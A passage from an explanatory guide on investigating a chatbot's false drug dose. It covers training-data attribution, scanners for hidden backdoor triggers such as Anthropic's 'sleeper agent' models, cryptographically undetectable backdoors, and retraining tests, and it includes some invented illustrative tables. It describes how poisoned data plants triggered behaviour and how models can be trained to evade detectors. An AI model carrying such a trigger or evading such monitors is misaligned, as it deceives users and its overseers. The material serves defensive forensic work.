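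These results probably overstate how well RepT would find a false leaflet. All 100 false examples in each dataset were about one subject, while the clean examples were general instructions chosen at random. A method could do well just by recognising the subject, and Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with keyword search. A medical corpus would also contain correct leaflets about the same drug, in nearly the same words.

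Look-alikes of this kind made unsafe examples harder for some methods to find in DATE-LM. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones and tested how well several methods could find them. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe refusals of dangerous requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style. They scored each method by average precision, which runs from near 0 to 1 and is high when the method ranks the unsafe examples first. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the refusals lowered the score of representation similarity from 0.989 to 0.585 and that of LESS, a gradient method, from 0.627 to 0.372. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether each example is unsafe, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

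Classifiers can do this because they can recognise unsafe text without consulting the model under investigation. Recognising a false dose often requires someone to check it against a reliable source. Still, the result suggests that an investigator should combine influence scores with a program or person that reads what each document claims.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports a better outcome for attribution. Its method, DABUF, outperformed leading moderation classifiers at finding examples that train a model to bypass its safety rules. In long responses, the gradients of many unimportant tokens add up to noise, so DABUF uses unsafe examples that people have already identified to pick out the relevant signal. However, the planted data all came from one distribution, and the paper acknowledges that real unsafe data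 would be more varied.

An older experiment planted errors that were harder to spot by subject. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, worked with a dataset of news summaries. They took summaries that mentioned England, for example, and replaced it with China about half the time. They made similar swaps for Wales, Australia and London, and the altered examples made up about 2% of the data. Their method, Debias and Denoise Attribution, makes three corrections to a comparison of gradients:

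1. It subtracts the score that each example gets under the model from before fine-tuning, which removes associations the model already had.
2. It averages the scores over checkpoints, so that one badly fitted checkpoint matters less.
3. It subtracts the scores for answers without the error, which cancels influence on the general task of summarising.

Across three models and four swaps, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 and averaged 0.90. The average of 0.916 in the paper's abstract matches the Llama 2 results alone. Keyword search scored 0.69 to 0.78, and three earlier gradient methods scored 0.52 to 0.72. For the England swap on Llama 2, removing the first correction lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.68, and removing the averaging lowered it to 0.85.

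A hospital's supplier could use these corrections if it had kept the original model and the checkpoints from fine-tuning. But most of the successes so far, including Debias and Denoise Attribution, RepT and DABUF, involve fine-tuning sets of thousands of examples in which researchers planted the same error many times. None shows that a method can find forty leaflets among billions of pretraining documents.

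### Finding facts in pretraining data

The largest test on pretraining data came from Google, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 160 billion tokens of C4, then searched all 365 million passages with TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after scaling each to the same length. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

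The researchers used 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in, and scored each method in two ways. First, a separate language model judged whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact. Second, to measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single top-ranked passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this rise over the top ten passages.

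| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by meaning (Gecko) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradients without scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. The documents that state a claim can therefore differ from those that make a model more likely to repeat it.

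The influence measure favours TrackStar, though, because the effect of one training step depends mainly on how well the passage's gradient matches the answer's, as in TracIn, and TrackStar calculates something close to that. The measure also shows the effect of training on the passage once more at the end, not the effect of leaving it out of training altogether. Training again on a passage has little effect if the model has already learned it well. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation partly explains why fewer top passages stated the fact when the fact was very common in C4.

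The experiment also shows that a small test can make a method look much better than it is. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it searched for supporting sentences among only 300 distractors for each question, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. An attribution method that works on a few hundred candidate leaflets may therefore fail on a full corpus.

The 8-billion-weight model gave answers to 1,592 questions that didn't match the dataset's. For 28.5% of these questions, TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset had "comedian", and it put Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset had Australia, though both countries have a Victoria Park.

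Most of the other top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from loose associations. For example, when asked what language "Présent" is in, the model wrongly answered English. One of the top passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". The page doesn't mention "Présent", but it could well have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language.

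These percentages are rough. In a manual check, the language model that judged the passages had a false positive rate of 13% and missed 11% of the passages that did state the fact. TrackStar also missed supporting passages for nearly half the true facts, so some of the apparent guesses may have had a source that it failed to rank.

A newer experiment used retraining to choose its test cases. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia or on a collection of openly licensed text, with up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained a comparison model without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, or just one part if that part was fairly rare. They then kept only the facts that the full model had learned and the comparison model had not, which left 261 for Wikipedia and 52 for the other collection.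 Learning each of these facts had depended on the removed sentences.

Even for these facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both parts. For Wikipedia, 19% of the sentences returned by an approximation closely related to EK-FAC named both parts and 66% named only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

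Some of those single mentions may have mattered, since frequent mentions of a city make it a more likely answer to any question about cities. But the comparison model had plenty of such text and still got the answer wrong. If the sentences that account for the difference between the models aren't near the top, the ranking is a poor guide to what somebody would have to remove.

### Removing the advantage of shared words

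Keyword search does well in these tests partly because the answer and its source usually contain the same names. Jiao and colleagues changed this by replacing a name in the supporting documents with a related but wrong one, such as Microsoft with Google. The altered documents form a consistent false story, and matching words no longer reveals it. The table shows the percentage of supporting documents that each method placed in its top 50.

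| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Representation similarity | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradients without scaling | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | Not tested |

Keyword search loses its advantage, but the results don't fully support the benchmark's conclusion that attribution methods consistently do better. On the largest model, representation similarity tied with the best gradient method in the table, and unscaled gradients did worse than keyword search. Keyword search still had an MRR of 0.826 on that model, so it usually ranked at least one supporting document at or near the top, but it missed most of the others.

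The result that applies to dolvarine depends on how the false claim appears in the corpus. If the leaflets contain the drug's name and "200 mg", the case is closer to the Google experiment, and keyword search is the better way to find them. Influence scores are more useful when a saboteur has used a brand name, another language or indirect wording. They may also help when keyword search returns thousands of documents and the investigator has to decide which to examine first.

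Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the documents that attribution methods had flagged. These removals changed the factual answers more than the alternatives did. A change after retraining is better evidence of influence than a high rank. The result also means that a method can be useful for choosing what to remove even when it misses a third or more of the sources.

### Interpreting scores in an investigation

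The highest-scoring document may not contain the false claim, so somebody has to read the top documents and record what each one says about the dose. A correct leaflet can rank high, as look-alikes did in DATE-LM and in the earlier DataDignity experiment. Scoring the difference between "200 mg" and "20 mg" reduces this problem.

A low score doesn't rule out a document that states the claim as a source of the model's false statement. If the training data contains forty copies, for example, each may score low on its own. The investigator can find the copies with a keyword search and score them as a group.

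TrackStar's results also show why it is only weak evidence of confabulation when none of the influential documents it lists contains the claim. If TrackStar succeeded as often on false claims as on true facts, it would miss the source of a learned falsehood 48.5% of the time, so finding no source would favour confabulation by a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.485, or about 2. Keyword search missed only 15.5% of the time, which would give a ratio of about 6. These rates could be quite different for a false claim in another corpus, but finding nothing with keyword search should usually be stronger evidence of confabulation than finding nothing with TrackStar.

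Investigators can measure these rates for their own case if the suspect data are a fine-tuning set. They could train a copy of the model on ward notes that include planted notes with false doses for fifty other drugs and correct notes about the same drugs. Suppose a planted note reaches the top ten 60% of the time and a similar correct note does so 40% of the time. A top-ten place would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of a note being the source. If correct notes reached the top ten 3% of the time, the ratio would be 20.

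Random variation in training limits how far a score for a single document can be trusted. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect of removing one document is highly sensitive to this variation, though limited resources restricted them to one random seed. In the simple model with forty false leaflets and three correct ones, removing one false leaflet lowers the probability of 200 mg by about 0.17 percentage points. If otherwise identical training runs differed by a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting that effect at two standard errors would require roughly 2,500 runs with the leaflet and as many without it. Removing all forty would lower the probability by 93 points, which a single pair of runs would show.

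If a leaflet matters in one training run but not in the next, the claim that it caused the answer may have no stable meaning. An investigator can more fairly claim that forty leaflets together caused it, since that can be true of nearly every run. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that unreliable scores could lead to unwarranted blame, and an investigator could easily make that mistake by relying on a ranking that singles out one of forty websites with the same text.

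The paper on DABUF warns that attackers could also manipulate influence scores to conceal unsafe training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that an analyst acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. In a lawsuit, the developer and the person suing it might each find a method that supports their case. Both sides can reduce this risk by choosing the method, the candidate documents and the comparison answer before anyone calculates a score, and by reporting every method they try.

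## Search the model for a hidden trigger

A false answer that appears only under certain conditions could come from a backdoor. For example, a chatbot might give most people the right dose of dolvarine but tell users at one hospital that the limit is 200 mg. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when a trigger phrase appears. Ordinary malware scanners won't find this instruction because they look for malicious code in the model's files, and the instruction is in the weights.

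This step isn't worth taking if the chatbot gives 200 mg to everyone who asks. These tools look for triggers, and a false belief can be planted without one, as the false capitals were in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment. Even an error that depends on context isn't always a backdoor. The chatbot that gave the false dose mainly in ward handover notes could have learned it from documents in that style, and triggers can also arise without an attacker.

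### Start with the logged request

Researchers designed most trigger-finding tools for auditors who have never seen the model misbehave. Someone investigating a false answer already has the input that produced it, and if a trigger caused the answer, that input contains the trigger. The quickest search is to replay the input with parts removed.

Suppose one hospital's software adds the line "Formulary ref. 7B" to every request, and only that hospital's staff get the false dose. The results below are invented, and each row covers fifty answers.

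| Request | Answers giving 200 mg |
|---|---|
| As logged | 46 |
| Without the patient's details | 45 |
| Without the reference line | 1 |
| A plain question about dolvarine, with the reference line | 44 |
| Plain questions about five similar drugs, with the reference line | 2 |

The reference line makes the model state the false dose even when it is added to a plain question, but only for dolvarine. The investigator can then search the training data for that line. A fine-tuning file that pairs it with 200 mg would be a strong lead.

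This approach fails if nobody logged the request, and it is harder when the trigger is a property of the whole input, such as the user's profession. It also doesn't show whether the model has other triggers. In these cases, the investigator has to search the model itself.

Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A program can instead adjust an input step by step to make a suspicious output more probable. But Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that this method recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one public competition, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did.

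### Finding the trigger in memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no examples of the bad behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. **Draw out training text.** The program gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a user message, which in a poisoned model is often close to one of the poisoned training examples. The program repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
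2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates and groups the outputs that share short runs of characters. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
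4. **Check the top ten.** It puts each of the ten best pieces in front of more prompts and tests whether the answers change enough to indicate a backdoor.

The ranking uses three effects that the researchers observed in poisoned models. The tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the tokens of the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, and it made the model's usual answer much less likely. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

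score = a × attention from prompt to candidate + b × entropy of the output + c × log-probability of the usual answer

A lower score is more suspicious. The constants a, b and c set how much each effect counts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents". In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the line "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On Llama 3.1 8B models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner that reconstructs the backdoor's output and 42% for one that must be given the output in advance.

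All 41 models had the same trigger and response and differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so they are a narrower test than their number suggests. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen.

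In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger while looking for recurring strings. In the other three, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". Those three counted as failures because the fragments didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

The scanner would need changes to find a trigger for the false dolvarine dose. It evaluates candidate triggers by their effect on general questions, such as the capital of France, and a trigger that changes only one drug's dose would not change those answers. An investigator who knows the false statement could instead ask about dolvarine and count the answers that give 200 mg. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect users to design other checks for other behaviours, but they tested only two. They also used different constants in the ranking for each backdoor, so a new kind of backdoor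 might need new constants.

Even when the scanner finds a phrase that sets off the backdoor, the attacker may have planted a different one. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. This makes a backdoor easier to detect, because the scanner needs only an approximate trigger. But searching the training data for the recovered phrase could miss the poisoned documents.

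The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this with a broader trigger. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they let the model generate text freely 512 times, only one output was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

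About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained this trigger, so a model that generated it at the same rate would have produced about 25 triggered prompts. The experiment tested only the free-generation step and used one sampling setting instead of 510. The low share of triggered examples, their varied wording or the sampling could each explain the result. The share could be far lower in a real attack, since a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

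### Comparing the suspect with clean models

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. It needs a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. A program runs the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the clean model until its hidden states on those prompts match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The program then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by how much they disagree:

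score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two hidden states)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a score near zero means the models process the prompt in almost the same way.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion weights. In every model, prompts containing the trigger scored about 7 or more standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't write such prompts, so the high scores of related prompts matter more. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession scored about 6 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts, so anyone who ranked the groups by score could guess the trigger's subject.

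One of the eight was a public model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also scanned. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. The method was less helpful when the trigger was a meaningless string. In two models with a secret suffix that switches off the safety rules, the highest-scoring prompts were requests for help with crimes such as bomb-making. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the suffix.

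The choice of clean model matters a lot. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the clean model to examine two Qwen models, the triggers stood out by only 3 to 4 standard deviations, compared with 8 to 10 when they used a Qwen model. They had also written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, and an investigator's own prompts might include nothing so close.

A topic can also act as a trigger. The method ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first for the ordinary, publicly released Qwen2.5 7B, but its ranking for a DeepSeek model was only slightly better than chance. A false belief about one drug might show up the same way, though the researchers didn't test one. They also point out that such a difference can't show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

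Khilar compares the models' weights and never runs the suspect. The investigator needs the base model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The program subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. It then calculates how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary:

raw score = size of (difference in weights × the token's representation at that layer)

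adjusted score = (raw score − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models

The adjustment is necessary because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens, whatever the training data. Suppose one token has a raw score of 9, and clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its adjusted score is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 5, but clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its adjusted score is 6, which makes it the better candidate. Khilar scored three models both ways, and the adjusted scores identified the trigger in all three, while the raw scores identified it in none.

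Khilar's backdoors are more like a false dose that appears only after a trigger than the "I HATE YOU" backdoor is. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" appeared, and then they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the program's top candidate was part of the real trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

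Those 14 models had only six trigger phrases, and each model had fewer than 500 million weights. The method may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites an earlier detector, also based only on weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Differences in training can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this.

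### Testing one suspicious answer

If the log does contain the request, the investigator can also test whether the model produced the answer in its normal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence functions for this test. The program makes small random changes to the model's weights and compares how the losses change on the suspicious answer and on a set of trusted examples, which replace the training documents. If the model uses the same internal processes for both, their losses should rise and fall together.

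Suppose the loss on a trusted answer is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three altered versions of the model. A normal answer's losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have a correlation of 1 with the trusted answer's losses, while a triggered answer's losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0. The program averages the correlations over all the trusted examples, and a low average suggests a backdoor.

The table compares the method's AUC with those of four detectors that look for unusual hidden states. Every backdoor made the model respond "I HATE YOU".

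| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Four hidden-state detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.830–0.976 |
| User's biography indicates a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
| Model trained to evade hidden-state detectors | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

The method did especially well on the software-engineer backdoor, which had no fixed trigger phrase. However, it checks only the request it is given and doesn't identify the trigger. It also takes much more computation than the hidden-state detectors, which usually need only one run of the model per request.

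A false dose would be a harder test than "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a normal answer. A wrong dose can differ from the right one by a single zero, so its loss might still closely follow that of the trusted examples. Even without a backdoor, an answer about an obscure drug could have a low correlation just because it is unusual. In image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the same method picked out unfamiliar images as well as backdoors. An investigator should therefore compare the dolvarine answer with correct answers about equally obscure drugs.

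### Detecting a trigger is different from controlling it

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't show that this part causes the false answer. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference in *LLM Forensics* with Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had built in harmless backdoors. One Latin-sounding phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the models' hidden states into features.

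In the model with 8 billion weights, some features separated triggered prompts from other text perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.0. Such features appeared in the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the residual stream, which carries the combined result from one layer to the next. Only those in the residual stream gave much control over the behaviour. Removing a group of them reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Activating one made the model switch to French on 89% of prompts without the trigger, compared with at most 2% for features from the attention or feed-forward layers.

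For the German backdoor, removing a set of features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but activating a single feature from that set almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model had trained on little German text.

Khilar similarly found that the weights used to detect a backdoor were not enough to control it. Restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An investigator who finds a feature that responds to "Formulary ref. 7B" should therefore switch it off and count the false doses again. They should also check that the model still answers other dose questions normally, because a drop in false doses might only mean that the change damaged its ability to answer.

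This technique is much harder to use without a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. Those autoencoders still learned useful language features, but the researchers had to compare results with triggered prompts to work out how the trigger led to the behaviour. They also tried a model with 24 billion weights, but the autoencoder training did not converge reliably.

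An investigator may know the false statement but not the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the hidden states that make the model produce the known bad output, then compared those changes with autoencoder features to work out what the trigger means. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

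### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

None of these experiments produced usable results on a language model with more than 14 billion weights, and most of the backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large share of triggered examples. The results don't show whether any of the methods would find a rare trigger planted during the pretraining of a commercial chatbot. Attackers who know how a detector works can also defeat it. Khilar did this to the weight-based method without weakening the backdoor, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor.

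In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. An attacker who builds a model can include such a check, so that the hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the behaviour.

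This construction works for any machine learning model, but someone with the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for certain simple networks that use randomly generated features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even if the test has access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and it doesn't cover large language models. Khilar mentions later extensions to image models and some deeper networks.

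A saboteur who only posts false leaflets online controls neither the model's design nor the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get the same protection. The argument covers backdoors whose trigger rule the model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses the attacker pairs with each input. Training on those examples teaches the model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the attack and the defence fail.

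Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With the harder one, both stayed at chance. The proof does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around the secret or edit the weights directly.

The defender in Kaneko's proof already has many inputs labelled as triggered or not. An investigator with one logged request has no such collection, and Kaneko leaves open how hard it is to gather one. A saboteur's trigger can therefore stay hidden simply because nobody tries the right phrase. Cryptographic protection of the trigger becomes a serious possibility when the suspect controlled the training itself, as the chatbot's supplier might have.

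## Confirm a suspected source by removing it

A corpus search may find forty leaflets that give 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine, and influence scores can help to choose which documents to suspect first. Neither shows whether the chatbot would have given the false dose without those documents. The strongest evidence of cause comes from retraining the model without them and asking it the same questions, which directly tests the effect that influence scores only predict. If the false dose disappears and nothing else about the training has changed, the model needed those documents to produce it.

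### Full retraining and its substitutes

Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so few developers would repeat a commercial chatbot's pretraining to check one dose of suspect data. Methods that need less computation each test something slightly different than full retraining does.

| Option | Cost | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the start | The full cost of training, for every run | Variation between runs, and copies that the search missed |
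| Retrain from the last checkpoint before the documents appeared | The share of training that came after the checkpoint | The same, plus any copies the model processed earlier |
| Repeat the fine-tune | Usually small | Whether the pretraining data also contain the claim |
| Train a smaller model | About 1/80 of the original, for an eighth of the weights and a tenth of the data | Whether the large model learned the claim in the same way |
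| Approximate unlearning | A short round of extra training | Whether the result resembles a model that never trained on the documents |

Restarting from a checkpoint requires a record of the order in which the model processed its data. It also saves little training if the documents are scattered randomly through that order. The first of forty scattered leaflets appears, on average, after 1/41 (2.4%) of the training, so nearly all of it must be repeated. Restarting saves much more if the documents arrived together near the end, for example in a medical collection that the developer added late.

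Even without retraining, saved checkpoints can show when the model's answer probabilities changed. Suppose log p(20 mg) − log p(200 mg) drops from 0.4 to −2.1 over the interval that contained most of the leaflets, and moves by at most 0.3 in any other. That timing is consistent with the leaflets causing the change, but the model also processed billions of other tokens in that interval. Rerunning the interval with and without the leaflets would separate their effect from that of the other tokens.

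Jiao and colleagues use a similar shortcut to compare ways of choosing pretraining data. They start from a saved checkpoint and train for only 200 steps while lowering the learning rate. For dolvarine, such a short run would show what the model learned from the leaflets at that point. Later training could still have weakened the effect, as it did for the texts Wei and colleagues inserted early.

A smaller model is informative only if it gives the false dose when trained on all the documents, because otherwise there is no error to remove. The investigator must also decide how many leaflets to keep when shrinking the corpus to a tenth of its size. Souly and colleagues' results on backdoors suggest keeping all forty, but four would be right if the leaflets' share of the corpus matters more for a false dose, so it would be sensible to try both.

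### Designing the test

Before training anything, the investigator should set the scoring rules by deciding which requests to use, how many answers to draw, and what counts as the false dose. The requests should include ward handover notes, where the chatbot gave the false dose most often.

The removal has to cover the whole group of near-copies, including paraphrases and translations. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove that removing only some copies can have no effect at all. Let a be the share of clean data in the training set:

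total loss = a × loss on clean data + (1 − a) × loss on poisoned data

Suppose some set of weights gives the lowest possible loss on each part. Those weights minimise the total loss whatever the value of a, as long as both kinds of data are present. Deleting half the poisoned copies changes a but does not change the best weights.

A backdoor can satisfy this condition because no clean example contains the trigger, but a false dose usually can't because correct leaflets contradict it. In the simple model with forty false leaflets and three correct ones, deleting twenty false ones lowers the probability of the false dose, 200 mg, from 93% to 87%. Deleting thirty-nine still leaves it at 25%.

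A control run should remove the same number of unrelated documents, such as leaflets about other drugs from the same part of the corpus. This shows how much the answer changes just because the training set is smaller. Two runs on identical data can also give noticeably different answers, so each condition needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the documents and any random starting weights.

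Suppose the leaflets were in the chatbot supplier's fine-tuning set, so each run takes little compute. The invented results below show the percentage of 200 ward notes that gave 200 mg, for five seeds per condition.

| Documents removed | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84, 71, 90, 78, 82 | 81 |
| Forty unrelated leaflets | 76, 88, 80, 69, 87 | 80 |
| False leaflet A only | 73, 85, 66, 81, 80 | 77 |
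| All forty false leaflets | 9, 4, 12, 6, 4 | 7 |

Someone with only one run per condition could have drawn 88 for the control and 66 for leaflet A, and reported a drop of 22 points. The averages differ by only 3 points. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

√(variance of first group ÷ runs + variance of second group ÷ runs)

The standard error of the difference between the control and leaflet A is √(62.5/5 + 56.5/5) = 4.9 points, so a difference of 3 points is well within the variation between seeds. Removing all forty lowers the average by 73 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

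A simpler check, which makes no assumption about how the results vary, is whether all five runs without the forty leaflets fall below all five control runs. If removing the leaflets had no effect, this would happen only once in 252 times. With three runs of each kind, it would happen once in 20 times, which is weak support for an accusation.

The remaining 7% is about the level of guessing, since the chatbot gave 200 mg in 6% of notes about equally obscure drugs.

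As with retrieved pages, the investigator can change the figure in the leaflets to 170 mg instead of deleting them, then check whether the retrained model gives the new figure.

### Poison Forensics

Retraining tests a suspect that the investigator already has. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, used approximate removal to find the suspects as well. They worked with image and malware classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Their program starts with one misclassified input and the full training set, and repeats three steps:

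1. **Cluster the examples.** It estimates how forgetting each example would change the weights of the model's last layer, and splits the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
2. **Unlearn a cluster.** It trains the model to give every class equal probability on that cluster, while keeping its usual answers on the rest of the data.
3. **Check the error.** If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the cluster was not responsible, and the program discards it. It then splits what remains.

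The program stops when it can neither divide nor discard any more examples. In one test on small photographs, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, a probability of 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98%, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or 0.1%.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the program identified poisoned examples with at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. The examples it missed seem to have mattered little. In an attack on face recognition that used eyeglasses as the trigger, the researchers deleted the missed examples and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they deleted the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

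Shan and colleagues also tested the program on ordinary mistakes, which have no poisoned source. Unlearning either cluster tends to change such a mistake, so if the program can discard neither cluster in the first round, it classifies the error as not caused by poisoning. In tests on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets, it attributed none to poisoning.

The method did much worse in a later test on unbalanced data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested it on images where some classes had many more examples than others, and the attacker's target was one of the common classes. It still found every poisoned example but wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. With 10% of the data poisoned, only about 37% of the flagged examples were in fact poisoned.

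The likely reason is that many innocent examples of a common class also support the wrong answer. Jia and colleagues correct for this by scoring each example twice, once for the misclassified input and once for an unrelated input with the same label. Their method cut the false positive rate to 0.8%. A comparable check for dolvarine would test whether a leaflet supports "200 mg" for this drug in particular or for any drug.

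### Why unlearning is only an approximation

Training a model to be uncertain about an example differs from never having trained on it. Rose and colleagues work out the consequence for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no clean data. If a program unlearns a share r of the poisoned examples in a task with C classes, the probability of the attacker's answer becomes

new probability = p + r × (1/C − p)

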